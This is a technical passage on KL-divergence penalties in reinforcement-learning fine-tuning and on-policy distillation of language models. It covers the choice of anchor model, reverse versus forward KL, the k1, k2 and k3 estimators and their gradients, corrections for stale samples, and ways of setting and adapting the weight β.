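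Implementations differ in how many teachers they use, how much of each teacher's output they use, and whether they include a task reward. *Motif 3* (2026) used seven expert teachers and only the probability of each token the student had sampled, with no task reward or reference penalty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using two expert teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness and safety, and comparing probabilities over the whole vocabulary. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 also compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary, using more than ten teachers, and MiMo-V2-Flash could add an outcome reward to the teachers' signal.

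These reports show that the method is practical at scale, but not that it beats simpler methods. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a comparison in which well-tuned training on teacher-written responses did equally well, and averaging the weights recovered most of the gains. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) points out that on-policy training of agents that use tools also needs live interaction with those tools.

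Averaging is worth trying first because it needs no training and gives distillation a good starting point. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) starts distillation from an average to increase the overlap between student and teachers. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) starts from an equal average and, during distillation, adds more of an expert's weight changes where the student lags behind that expert. Across five areas, this recovered more of the experts' abilities than distillation from the equal average alone. *Branch and Consolidate* reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra used an earlier checkpoint of the student as an additional teacher for areas that no expert covered.

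### The student itself, shown the solution or feedback

A model can act as its own teacher if the teacher's prompt contains a solution or feedback that the student's prompt lacks, as in the case that Nicolicioiu and colleagues analyze. This needs no outside model, the vocabularies match, and the extra computation is one forward pass over a somewhat longer text.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, put a worked solution in the teacher's prompt and kept the teacher frozen at the starting model, which made training more stable. They call the method On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD). The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems:

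| Student | Before training | GRPO, best checkpoint | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |

OPSD generated one response of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000. OPSD used far fewer tokens, but it was clearly more accurate than GRPO only on the smallest of the three models. On the other two, it led by less than a point, and only at its best checkpoint. Zhao and colleagues also had to cap each token's contribution to the divergence, because without the cap, differences on stylistic words outweighed differences on mathematical ones and accuracy deteriorated.

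In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) developed Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a version that needs no worked solutions. The teacher's prompt contains error messages from the student's failed attempt and, if there is one, a successful attempt by the student at the same problem. On recent competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. But SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding GRPO's reward-based advantage to the self-teacher's signal helped a 0.6B model but slightly hurt the 8B one.

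The self-teacher must not change too fast. When it always used the student's latest weights, the best accuracy was 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Freezing the teacher gave most of the improvement, reaching 48.8%. A moving average with α = 1% reached 49.3%, and a blend of the current and initial teachers reached 50.6%.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found a more serious limit when they trained one model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the first stage, SDPO with a frozen teacher scored 56.4% on mathematics and GRPO scored 44.7%. After all four stages, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and it scored 9.9% on tool use, compared with 48.9% for the original model. With a 5% moving-average teacher, the model collapsed after the third stage. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

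Hübotter and colleagues reported slightly less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO, but they trained on coding alone. The model's average score on other tests fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics alone with SDPO lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 62.9% to 58.7%, while GRPO left it almost unchanged. SDPO seems much less likely to damage other abilities when a model trains on one subject than when it trains on several in succession.

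Wang and colleagues explain the forgetting with a theorem. Among all policies with a given success rate, the one closest to the starting model multiplies the probabilities of all correct responses by one factor and those of all incorrect responses by another. This is also the form of the optimum for a reward of 0 or 1. A self-teacher does more, because it also favours the wording and format of the particular solution in its prompt. If P is the policy that its token probabilities define and Q is the closest policy with the same success rate, then

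KL(P ‖ start) − KL(Q ‖ start) = KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ 0

The right-hand side is the extra drift, and it is zero only when the two policies agree.

Wang and colleagues also compared ways of updating the self-teacher during mathematics training. Updating it at every step with a 5% moving average gave an average score of 65.3% over five benchmarks. Applying the same total change at once every ten steps gave 71.8%, keeping the teacher frozen gave 71.9%, and fully replacing it every ten steps gave 72.9%. No single moving-average rate was best across subjects. As with reference resets, holding the teacher fixed and then replacing it worked better here than changing it quickly at every step.

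### Matching the anchor to the purpose

| Purpose | Anchor | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a learned reward model reliable | Supervised starting model | Can stall a long run |
| Continue a run that has stalled | Copy of the policy, refreshed every few hundred steps, with a larger β | No limit on total drift |
| Add skills the student lacks | Teacher with new abilities and high token overlap | Needs a shared vocabulary and access to token probabilities |
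| Restore lost skills | Earlier version, on prompts that exercise those skills | Erases new skills if the prompts cover them |
| Combine specialists | One expert per area, with the student starting from their averaged weights | Memory for every expert |
| Learn from solutions or error messages without an outside teacher | The student itself, frozen or refreshed at intervals | Forgetting when subjects follow one another |

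## Choosing the divergence and writing it into the loss

After choosing an anchor, we still have to choose the direction of the KL divergence, how many token probabilities to compare, how to estimate the divergence from samples, and where to add it. These choices interact. For example, the most common loss estimates the reverse KL correctly, but its gradient reduces the forward KL.

### Reverse or forward KL

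Both directions reach zero only when the policy and anchor agree, so a student that can match its teacher exactly has the same target either way. The direction matters when the student can't match the anchor, or when a reward pulls the policy away from it. Suppose an anchor splits nearly all its probability between two good tokens, and a small student can manage only one of two approximations:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
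| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Student that concentrates | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Student that spreads | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.60 |

The reverse KL is lower for the concentrated student, because the spread-out student puts half its probability on tokens the anchor almost never produces. The forward KL is lower for the spread-out student, because the concentrated student gives too little probability to token 2.

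With a reward, the two directions also have different optima. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the optimum under a forward penalty (which they call "reverse", the opposite of the usage here):

π(y) = β × π_ref(y) ÷ (λ − r(y))

where λ is the constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the earlier example, with reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the optima at β = 0.25 are:

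| Penalty | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Forward KL | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.71 |

The gap is far larger for responses the reference model almost never writes. Let C start at one in a billion, with A at 0.70 and B at 0.30. At β = 0.1 the reverse-KL optimum leaves C at about one in two million, while the forward-KL optimum gives it 87%. A forward penalty charges the policy for abandoning the reference model's usual responses, but hardly at all for adding unusual ones. If C's high reward is a reward model's mistake, only the reverse KL keeps C rare. (The policy would have to sample C before it could learn to produce it.)

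The variety of the model's outputs probably depends less on the direction of the divergence than on the penalty weight β and the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) cites GX-Chen and colleagues, who found that coverage depends mainly on these last two factors.

### How much of the vocabulary to compare

At each position, the program can compare the two models on every token in the vocabulary, on a short list of tokens, or only on the token the policy sampled. The full comparison gives the exact KL for that position but takes a lot of memory. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and two bytes per probability, a response of 20,480 tokens needs about 2 gigabytes for each model. Storing only the sampled tokens' probabilities takes 41 kilobytes per model.

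Using only the sampled token gives the same gradient on average, but with more noise. Chen and Pang (2026), in *Residual Advantage*, measured how this noise affects accuracy. They distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base with one response per prompt and no task reward, then averaged accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks. The student reached 27.5% with the full vocabulary and 24.8% with the sampled token. Reinforcement learning with only a checker's reward reached 25.7%, so in this setup the added noise was enough to make distillation worse than plain reinforcement learning.

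A top-k comparison uses k tokens per position, and it matters which model's list the program takes. Xu and colleagues kept the teacher's k most likely tokens, set the rest to zero probability and rescaled. The reward fell early, accuracy did not improve, and overlong responses became much more repetitive. A four-token vocabulary with k = 2 shows why:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
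| Student | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Teacher, cut to its own top two | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The reverse KL is infinite because the student gives some probability to tokens 3 and 4, which have zero probability under the truncated teacher. In code it becomes a very large number, and the strongest corrections apply to tokens that are missing only because the list was truncated. These include token 3, which the full teacher gives a higher probability than the student does.

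*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines top-k distillation over the student's most likely tokens and rescales both models' probabilities to sum to 1 on that list. Here the list is tokens 1 and 4, so the student's probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33 and the teacher's become 0.97 and 0.03. The KL is 0.53 nats, close to the exact 0.44, and it correctly shows that the student overuses token 4. The KL stays finite as long as the teacher gives every listed token some probability.

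The student's list still misses tokens with high probability under the teacher but low probability under the student, and the loss does not measure how much probability lies outside the list. The argument for using the student's list also relies more on this arithmetic than on direct testing, since Xu and colleagues did not test it and Lin and colleagues use sampled tokens in their own method.

To cover tokens that sampling misses, Chen and Pang included the teacher's most probable token in the loss wherever it differed from both the student's most probable token and the sampled token. This raised accuracy by 0.3 points when the student learned from the teacher alone, but lowered it by 0.4 to 2.2 points when the student was also trained on a checker's reward.

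### Three estimators and their gradients

John Schulman, the lead author of PPO, described three ways to estimate the reverse KL from sampled tokens. Each uses only the token's log-ratio, ℓ = ln(anchor ÷ policy):

k1 = −ℓ

k2 = ℓ² ÷ 2

k3 = e^ℓ − 1 − ℓ

k1 is the definition of the KL applied to one sample. It is right on average but noisy, and often negative. k3 adds e^ℓ − 1, which averages zero over the policy's samples, so k3 has the same average as k1. It is never negative and usually varies less. The average of k2 is close to the KL only when the two models are similar.

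When the program uses an estimator as a loss, the training library differentiates it automatically. Tang and Munos show that an unbiased estimate of the KL can still have a biased gradient. The policy affects the KL both through the probabilities in the log-ratio and by determining which tokens come up in the sample, so the full gradient has two parts:

gradient of E[k] = E[gradient of k] + E[k × gradient of ln π]

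Differentiating a loss gives only the first part. The yes/no example from the first section, where the policy's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the anchor's are 0.6 and 0.4, shows the consequences. The slope is the average gradient with respect to the policy's probability of "yes":

| | Value on "yes" | Value on "no" | Average value | Slope as a loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k1 | 0.405 | −1.386 | 0.226 | 0 |
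| k2 | 0.082 | 0.961 | 0.170 | 1.79 |
| k3 | 0.072 | 1.614 | 0.226 | 3.33 |
| Exact reverse KL | | | 0.226 | 1.79 |
| Exact forward KL | | | 0.311 | 3.33 |

When used as a loss, k1 has an expected gradient of zero, so it only adds noise. k2 gives the correct expected gradient for the reverse KL, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence itself. k3 estimates the divergence without bias, but its expected gradient is that of the forward KL.

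The k1 mistake is easy to make. The documentation of AReaL, an open-source training framework, describes adding a teacher to GRPO through a loss term equal to the student's log-probability minus the teacher's, weighted by 0.005. As described, that is k1 used as a loss, so on fresh samples the teacher would contribute nothing on average. The problem wouldn't be visible in the reward curve, because GRPO raises the reward even without the teacher. The framework's distillation-only mode correctly uses the log-ratio as a reward.

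The k3 mistake is more common, because GRPO's published loss uses k3. Tang and Munos call the restraint it provides incidental. That restraint comes entirely from the e^ℓ − 1 term, which is there to reduce noise. Doubling the term would leave the KL estimate unbiased but double the penalty's strength.

The difference between k2 and k3 grows as the models diverge. If the anchor gives a sampled token 20 times the probability that the policy does, k2 pushes the token's log-probability up with a strength of 3 and k3 with a strength of 19. If the anchor gives it one-twentieth of the policy's probability, k2 pushes it down with a strength of 3 and k3 with a strength of only 0.95. The downward push from k3 never exceeds 1, however low the anchor's probability is. This makes k3 a poor fit for distillation, where the student has to unlearn behaviors that the teacher doesn't have.

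Experiments support this account. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, using the initial model as the reference, and k3 reached about the same reward at a given KL as the correct gradient did. When they distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one, the correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 made little progress. Xu and colleagues compared k2 and k3 in a run with both a teacher and a checker. Training rewards were similar, but k2 scored 1.4 points higher on AIME 2024. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so the result is weak evidence, though it is consistent with the theory.

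A program can get both a correct value and a correct gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes "k3+", which reports the value of k3 and applies the gradient of k2. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Matching*, extend the k2 idea to the whole objective by minimising

(β × ln(π ÷ π_ref) − A)² ÷ (2β)

where A is an advantage that takes account of the KL penalty and is held constant during differentiation. On fresh samples, this squared error has exactly the gradient of the KL-penalised reward objective, with the sign reversed because it is a loss.

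The gradient of that objective also includes each token's effect on the log-ratios of later tokens, which k2 and k3 omit when applied token by token. When Tang and Munos distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one, whole-response gradients reduced the KL faster than the best token-level version, especially after noise reduction. But whole-response gradients are noisier because they sum over more terms, and the token-level form remains the usual choice.

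### Samples that are slightly stale

The identities above assume that the responses were sampled from the current policy. But developers often generate a large batch and use it for several updates, or generate text on separate machines whose copy of the policy is a few updates behind. The samples then come from an older policy, π_old.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO corrects its reward term, but not its KL term, for the mismatch between the current policy and the old policy that generated the samples. They multiply each token's k3 estimate by the importance weight w = π ÷ π_old, which gives more weight to tokens that the current policy is more likely to write than the old one was. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the same correction in the training of a large production model.

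The correction also fixes the gradient of k3, provided the program differentiates w as well. The gradient of w is w × gradient of ln π, so the gradient of w × k3 is

w × [(e^ℓ − 1 − ℓ) + (1 − e^ℓ)] × gradient of ln π = −w × ℓ × gradient of ln π

The exponentials cancel, leaving w times the gradient of k2. This also holds on fresh samples, where w equals 1 but its gradient is not zero.

Without the correction, stale samples can produce very large updates. Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.1, the current policy gives it 0.001, and the reference model gives it 0.5. Plain k3 pushes the token up with a strength of 499. The corrected version multiplies w = 0.01 by a log-ratio of 6.2, for a strength of about 0.06. DeepSeek's report attributes noisy updates and unstable training to such unbounded weights. DeepSeek also drops responses with a negative advantage when the current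 policy has moved too far from the one that generated them, which improved stability in some runs.

Token-level weights are only an approximate correction, because they do not account for the old policy having written the preceding text. An exact correction would multiply the weights of all the tokens in a response. If every token's weight were 1.01, the product over 1,000 tokens would be about 21,000, so a few responses could dominate an update. For older data, Tang and Munos point to a penalty on the squared log-ratio of the whole response, which they describe as the only penalty that preserves the intended optimum whichever policy wrote the samples. For data a few updates old, token-level weights are simpler.

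Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on number puzzles with uncorrected penalties at β = 0.005, using samples 5, 10 and 20 updates old. Training could become unstable with no penalty, with k1 as a loss or with k3 in the reward, but it stayed stable with k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss. This suggests that some biased penalties can help with stale data.

### Inside the reward or in a separate loss

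A penalty in the reward enters the update as a fixed number that multiplies the gradient of ln π, which supplies the second part of the full gradient. For k1 the first part is zero on average, so k1 in the reward is correct by itself. k3 needs both parts. Shah and colleagues tested the four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using fresh samples, mathematics problems and four values of β:

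| Estimator | In the reward | As a loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k1 | Stable, with the best scores | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Stable, with lower scores |

At β = 0.05, putting k1 in the reward scored higher than using k3 as a loss. With Qwen, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions; with Llama, it was 16% and 4%. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss, which makes its gradient correct, also beat using it only as a loss. But scores generally rose as β fell, and the best run in a separate test on code reasoning had no penalty. Part of k1's lead could therefore come from restraining the policy less at the same β.

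Xu and colleagues got the opposite result with a teacher. Training collapsed early when they added β times the sum of a response's log-ratios to its reward before GRPO calculated the advantages. It was stable when they left the reward alone and added k2 as a separate loss. The student was DeepScaleR-1.5B-8K, which is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B after an earlier round of reinforcement learning, and the teacher was Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. β was 0.002, and there was no separate reference penalty. Each step used 64 prompts with 16 responses per prompt and up to 20,480 tokens per response.

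The formula for the collapsed run suggests two causes. One is that the penalty grows with response length. If the log-ratio averages −0.1 per token, a response that is 5,000 tokens longer loses an extra 5,000 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 1 point, which cancels the reward for a correct answer. The other is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. When all 16 responses are wrong, their rewards differ only through the teacher term, and the division scales those differences up to full-sized advantages, however small β is. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, which discards the teacher's token-by-token information.

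Shah and colleagues' setup avoided most of these problems. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, and the advantage calculation did not divide by the standard deviation. The divergence began at zero because the reference was the policy's starting point. Their result supports using k1 in the reward for short responses and a nearby reference model, but it doesn't extend to a distant teacher and long chains of reasoning.

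In Xu and colleagues' stable run, the gradient for each token on fresh samples is

(A + β × ℓ) × gradient of ln π

where A is the ordinary GRPO advantage. A separate k2 loss is thus equivalent to adding the weighted log-ratio to each token's advantage after normalisation. The collapsed run added a total for the whole response before normalisation. That difference matters more than whether the code calls the term a reward or a loss.

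The equivalence no longer holds once the program clips updates. PPO and GRPO limit how far one batch can change a token's probability, and this limit applies to a term inside the advantage but not to a separate loss. In Chen and Pang's experiments, training with only the checker's reward gave a score of 25.7%. Adding a reverse-KL loss raised it to 26.1%, while adding the log-ratio to each token's advantage instead raised it to 27.3% at the best weight they tried. In a related comparison that replaced the log-ratio with a bounded signal, the teacher accounted for 28% of the update when its signal was inside the advantage and 44% when it was a separate loss. The separate loss also moved the update further from the direction given by the checker's reward.

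Libraries use different names for these options. In veRL, the framework Xu and colleagues used, `kl` means k1, `mse` means k2 and `low_var_kl` means k3. To put k1 in the reward, Shah and colleagues recommend setting `use_kl_in_reward` to true and `kl_penalty` to `kl` in veRL, or choosing `k1` and leaving `use_kl_loss` off in OpenRLHF.

### One training step

The pseudocode below combines GRPO with a token-level reverse-KL penalty and works with either a reference model or a teacher. The KL line multiplies w by the difference in log-probabilities and treats that difference as a constant. This gives the gradient of k2 on fresh samples and a weighted version of that gradient on stale ones. The code computes k3 only for monitoring.

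A short training run with all advantages set to zero and an anchor that differs from the policy is a useful check before a full run. The measured KL should fall, but it rose in Tang and Munos's small-scale test with k1 as a loss.

```
# 1. Generate and score
for each prompt:
    responses = old_policy.sample(prompt, n=16)
    lp_old    = log-probabilities of the sampled tokens under old_policy
    rewards   = [score(prompt, y) for y in responses]
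    A         = (rewards - mean(rewards)) / (std(rewards) + 0.000001)

# 2. One forward pass of the anchor, without gradients
lp_anchor = anchor.logprobs(responses)

# 3. Update the policy
for each mini-batch:
    lp = policy.logprobs(responses)              # with gradients
    w  = exp(lp - lp_old)                        # importance weight

    reward_term = min(w * A, clip(w, 1 - eps, 1 + eps) * A)

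    gap     = stop_gradient(lp - lp_anchor)      # minus the log-ratio
    kl_term = w * gap                            # one value per token

    loss = -mean_over_tokens(reward_term - beta * kl_term)
    take an optimiser step on loss

    # 4. Monitor the divergence
    log_ratio = stop_gradient(lp_anchor - lp)
    record mean_over_tokens(stop_gradient(w) * (exp(log_ratio) - 1 - log_ratio))
```

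## Setting the weight

The weight β sets how much reward is needed to offset a given amount of divergence. At β = 0.1, one unit of reward offsets 10 nats. Published values range from 0.001 to 1 or more, but they aren't always directly comparable because their units can differ by a factor of hundreds.

### Units

In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025), PPO subtracts β times the log-ratio of the whole response from a reward of 0 or 1. Suppose a policy writes 4,000-token responses and diverges from its anchor by an average of 0.05 nats per token, or 200 nats per response. With β = 0.002, the average penalty is 0.4, which is less than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 10, ten times that reward. For a 100-token summary with the same divergence per token, β = 0.05 would give a penalty of only 0.25.

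If the program penalizes the average divergence per token rather than the total over the response, an average of 0.05 with β = 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.0025. Multiplying the weight on the total by the response length gives the equivalent weight on the average, so a weight of 0.002 becomes 8 for a 4,000-token response.

GRPO's β belongs with the per-response values, even though its usual loss looks like the per-token convention. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) writes the loss as an average over a response's tokens that includes both the reward term and the KL term, so dividing by the length doesn't change their balance. With the k2 gradient, each token's update is proportional to its advantage plus β times its log-ratio. For a log-ratio of −0.05 and β = 0.002, the KL term contributes −0.0001 against an advantage of about 1. This small contribution still matters because most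 tokens have little influence on whether the answer is right, so over many responses their advantages nearly cancel, while the pull toward the anchor keeps the same sign.

The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's text, so at their β = 0.1, the penalty for 10 nats of divergence cancels one standard deviation of reward. Doubling all the rewards in PPO has the same effect as halving β, but it changes nothing in GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group. In a group of two, rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 give advantages of −1 and +1, as rewards of 0 and 1 do. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that with groups of two, the objective resembles that of methods that learn only from which response is better, and that dropping the division by the standard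 deviation brings it close to the usual RLHF objective.

### Why the effective weight differs from the nominal one

Dividing by the group's standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. *Plan-R1* (2025), which applies GRPO to trajectory planning, proves that the standard deviation never exceeds 0.5 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the division at least doubles the reward's influence. A β tuned under GRPO is therefore at least twice as strong, relative to the reward, in Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when only one response in the group succeeds, dropping the division shrinks the advantage by a factor of nearly 3 in a group of 8 and up to about 10 in groups of 64 to 128. *Plan-R1* restores the balance with a constant scaling factor, though lowering β would have the same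 effect.

The division may matter less for accuracy than for the meaning of β. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% with two random seeds, and standard GRPO reached 52.6%. The average difference between the methods was smaller than the difference between the two Dr. GRPO seeds.

When the reward is 0 or 1, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the policy's success rate on a prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces this result to earlier work on pass@k. The function rises from 0 to 3.14 as p goes from 0 to 1. Its slope is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%, so the reward outweighs the penalty most on the hardest prompts the policy can still sometimes solve. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* points out that, because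 the function is curved, subtracting the KL from the reward before normalisation gives a different objective from subtracting it afterwards. According to *ARES* (2025), subtracting it before normalisation also raises the variance of the advantages.

In groups where every response passes or every response fails, only the KL term acts, as *ExTra* (2026) proves formally. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) gives the resulting change in a behaviour's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) as

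learning rate × β × (reference's probability − policy's probability)

so the update moves the policy straight back toward the reference. The share of such groups changes during training. With eight responses per prompt, fewer than 1% of groups are uniform at a success rate of 50%, but 66% are at 95%. A reference penalty then spends most of its prompts undoing what the reward taught, with β unchanged. Some programs discard uniform groups, which removes the anchor's pull along with them. Logging the share of uniform groups next to β makes this drift visible.

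### Choosing a KL budget and sweeping β

Deciding how much divergence is acceptable is easier than starting from β. If a policy produces only a subset of the reference model's responses and keeps their relative probabilities, its KL from the reference model is −ln(the subset's total probability under the reference model). A KL of 6 nats therefore corresponds to keeping about 1 in 400 responses sampled from the reference model, and 10 nats to about 1 in 22,000. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats when training for vivid description and 10 when training for positive sentiment. Their continuations were 24 tokens long, so these targets equal 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token.

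*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) searched initial values of β between 0.2 and 0.4 and rejected any run that finished over a budget of 20 nats, because larger divergences tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. For longer responses, a per-token budget is more practical. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, holds the KL between 0.10 and 0.20 nats per token. At 0.15 nats per token, a 4,000-token response would be 600 nats from the reference.

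For a given KL budget, a first guess at β is the slope, at that budget, of the curve showing the highest reward attainable at each KL. The slope equals β at the optimum because further divergence improves the objective only while it adds more than β of reward per nat. In the earlier three-response example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.1 raised the reward by 0.29 and the KL by 1.7 nats, or 0.17 of reward per nat, which lies between the two weights.

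Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, cite an observation by Bai and colleagues that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL. If the gain is c × √KL, then maximising c × √KL − β × KL gives

KL = (c ÷ 2β)²

and the penalty at that point is half the reward gain. A run expected to gain 0.4 of reward within 10 nats would start at β = 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.02. The same formula implies that halving β quadruples the KL. It is only a rough guide, but it explains why a sweep should use a logarithmic grid, such as 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, with finer steps near the budget.

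*Learning When to Plan* (2025) shows that the range of good weights can be narrow. It trained Llama-3.1-8B agents with PPO to play Crafter, a survival game, at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3. Results were similar from 0.1 to 0.2 and best at 0.1. At 0.05 the agent tended to plan only once, at the start of an episode, and at 0.3 it kept making invalid moves.

A weight of zero belongs in the sweep too, though its effect varies. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a penalty got worse during training when the reward came only at the end of an episode. Those experiments trained models from scratch, and the penalty they tested was for divergence from the policy that had generated the batch, so it mainly protected against stale data. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, used β = 0 for all the reinforcement learning that produced their teachers.

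It helps to plot reward against KL, because β alone does not determine a run's final KL. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KL values. The plot can also help distinguish a bad weight from poor optimisation. For one task with a known reward, they estimated the best possible reward at each KL by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r ÷ β). After 2 million training continuations, their policies were well below that curve, and longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate is practical only at small KL values.

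The final choice among runs requires a measure other than the training reward, because the training reward will usually favour the smallest β. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to write summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, with length as the only reward, and summary quality fell as the length reward rose. For their main experiment, they trained on one model's scores and used a separate judge to compare the results on 1,000 held-out prompts. When the reward comes from a checker, held-out problems and a test of unrelated skills can serve as the separate measure.

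### Letting a controller adjust β

Ziegler and colleagues dealt with the variation between seeds by fixing the KL and letting β move. After each measurement their controller computes

e = (KL − target) ÷ target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

Here are four illustrative steps with a target of 6 nats and an initial β of 0.1:

| Measured KL | e | New β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | −0.5, limited to −0.2 | 0.0980 |
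| 5.4 | −0.1 | 0.0970 |
| 6.6 | +0.1 | 0.0980 |
| 9.0 | +0.5, limited to +0.2 | 0.1000 |

Each step changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 steps and a tenfold change takes about 115. That was fast enough for Ziegler and colleagues, whose runs had nearly 2,000 batches. In a 50-step distillation run, the initial β would largely determine the outcome.

The controller can also overshoot. A policy that starts at the reference has a KL of zero, so β falls by 2% a step until the policy reaches the target. If that takes 50 steps, β drops from 0.1 to 0.036, which leaves only a weak penalty to keep the KL from rising past the target. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) shows a PPO run with adaptive control, starting at β = 0.05, whose reward began to fall halfway through because the policy had moved so far from the original that the KL term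 dominated the reward.

*Pixelis* uses a controller that also responds to the accumulated error and to the latest change in it:

β ← β × (1 + 0.30 × e + 0.05 × sum of past e + 0.10 × change in e)

where e is the smoothed KL per token minus a target of 0.15. If the KL stays at 0.25, β grows by about 3% a step at first and by 13% after 20 steps. *Pixelis* reports that this settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional rule, and keeps β between 0.001 and 100 as a safeguard. With GRPO, *ARES* recommends a separate KL loss for such control, so that changing β does not also disturb the advantages.

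A per-update KL budget limits how far the policy moves in one step, but not its total distance from the anchor. *LoGRA* (2026) compared such budgets over two seeds. Late in training, accuracy was 70.3% with no KL control, 71.0% with a budget of 0.00015 nats, and 63.4% with a budget of 0.0015 nats. The tighter budget helped slightly at best, and the looser one lowered accuracy.

### Previewing other weights without retraining

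A sweep over β normally means one training run per value. Liu and colleagues avoid most of them by using the closed-form optimum. If π_β is the optimum at weight β, then the optimum at weight β ÷ λ is

π_ref × (π_β ÷ π_ref)^λ

rescaled to sum to one. Starting from the three-response optimum at β = 1 (0.56, 0.33 and 0.11), λ = 4 gives 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, the same as the β = 0.25 row of the earlier table.

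To generate text, the program runs both models on the same prefix and mixes their logits:

logits = λ × trained model's logits + (1 − λ) × reference model's logits

It then samples the next token as usual. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, λ = 1 gives the trained model, and λ = 2 estimates the model that training with half the penalty weight would produce. This takes twice the time and memory of ordinary generation. The method is approximate because mixing token by token differs from mixing whole responses, and because training may have stopped well short of the optimum.

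Liu and colleagues checked the previews against retrained models. They fine-tuned T5-Large to summarise Reddit posts at β = 0.1, then previewed weights from 0.2 down to 0.01. The previewed and retrained models had similar win rates, even at λ = 10, and both gave better summaries at a weight smaller than 0.1. In another case, the previews correctly indicated that a larger weight was needed.

Large values of λ are less reliable on other tasks. Liu and colleagues asked a PaLM 2 model to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. The model invented content at λ = 0.011, followed the instruction at λ = 2, and copied the arguments word for word with stray characters inserted at λ = 5. The chat model Zephyr-7B lost coherence at λ = 10. The method is probably best used to narrow a sweep to two or three values before retraining at each.

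*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same formula during training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It sets β separately for each pair by estimating how the model would behave under a slightly different β, reusing logits the training step has already computed.

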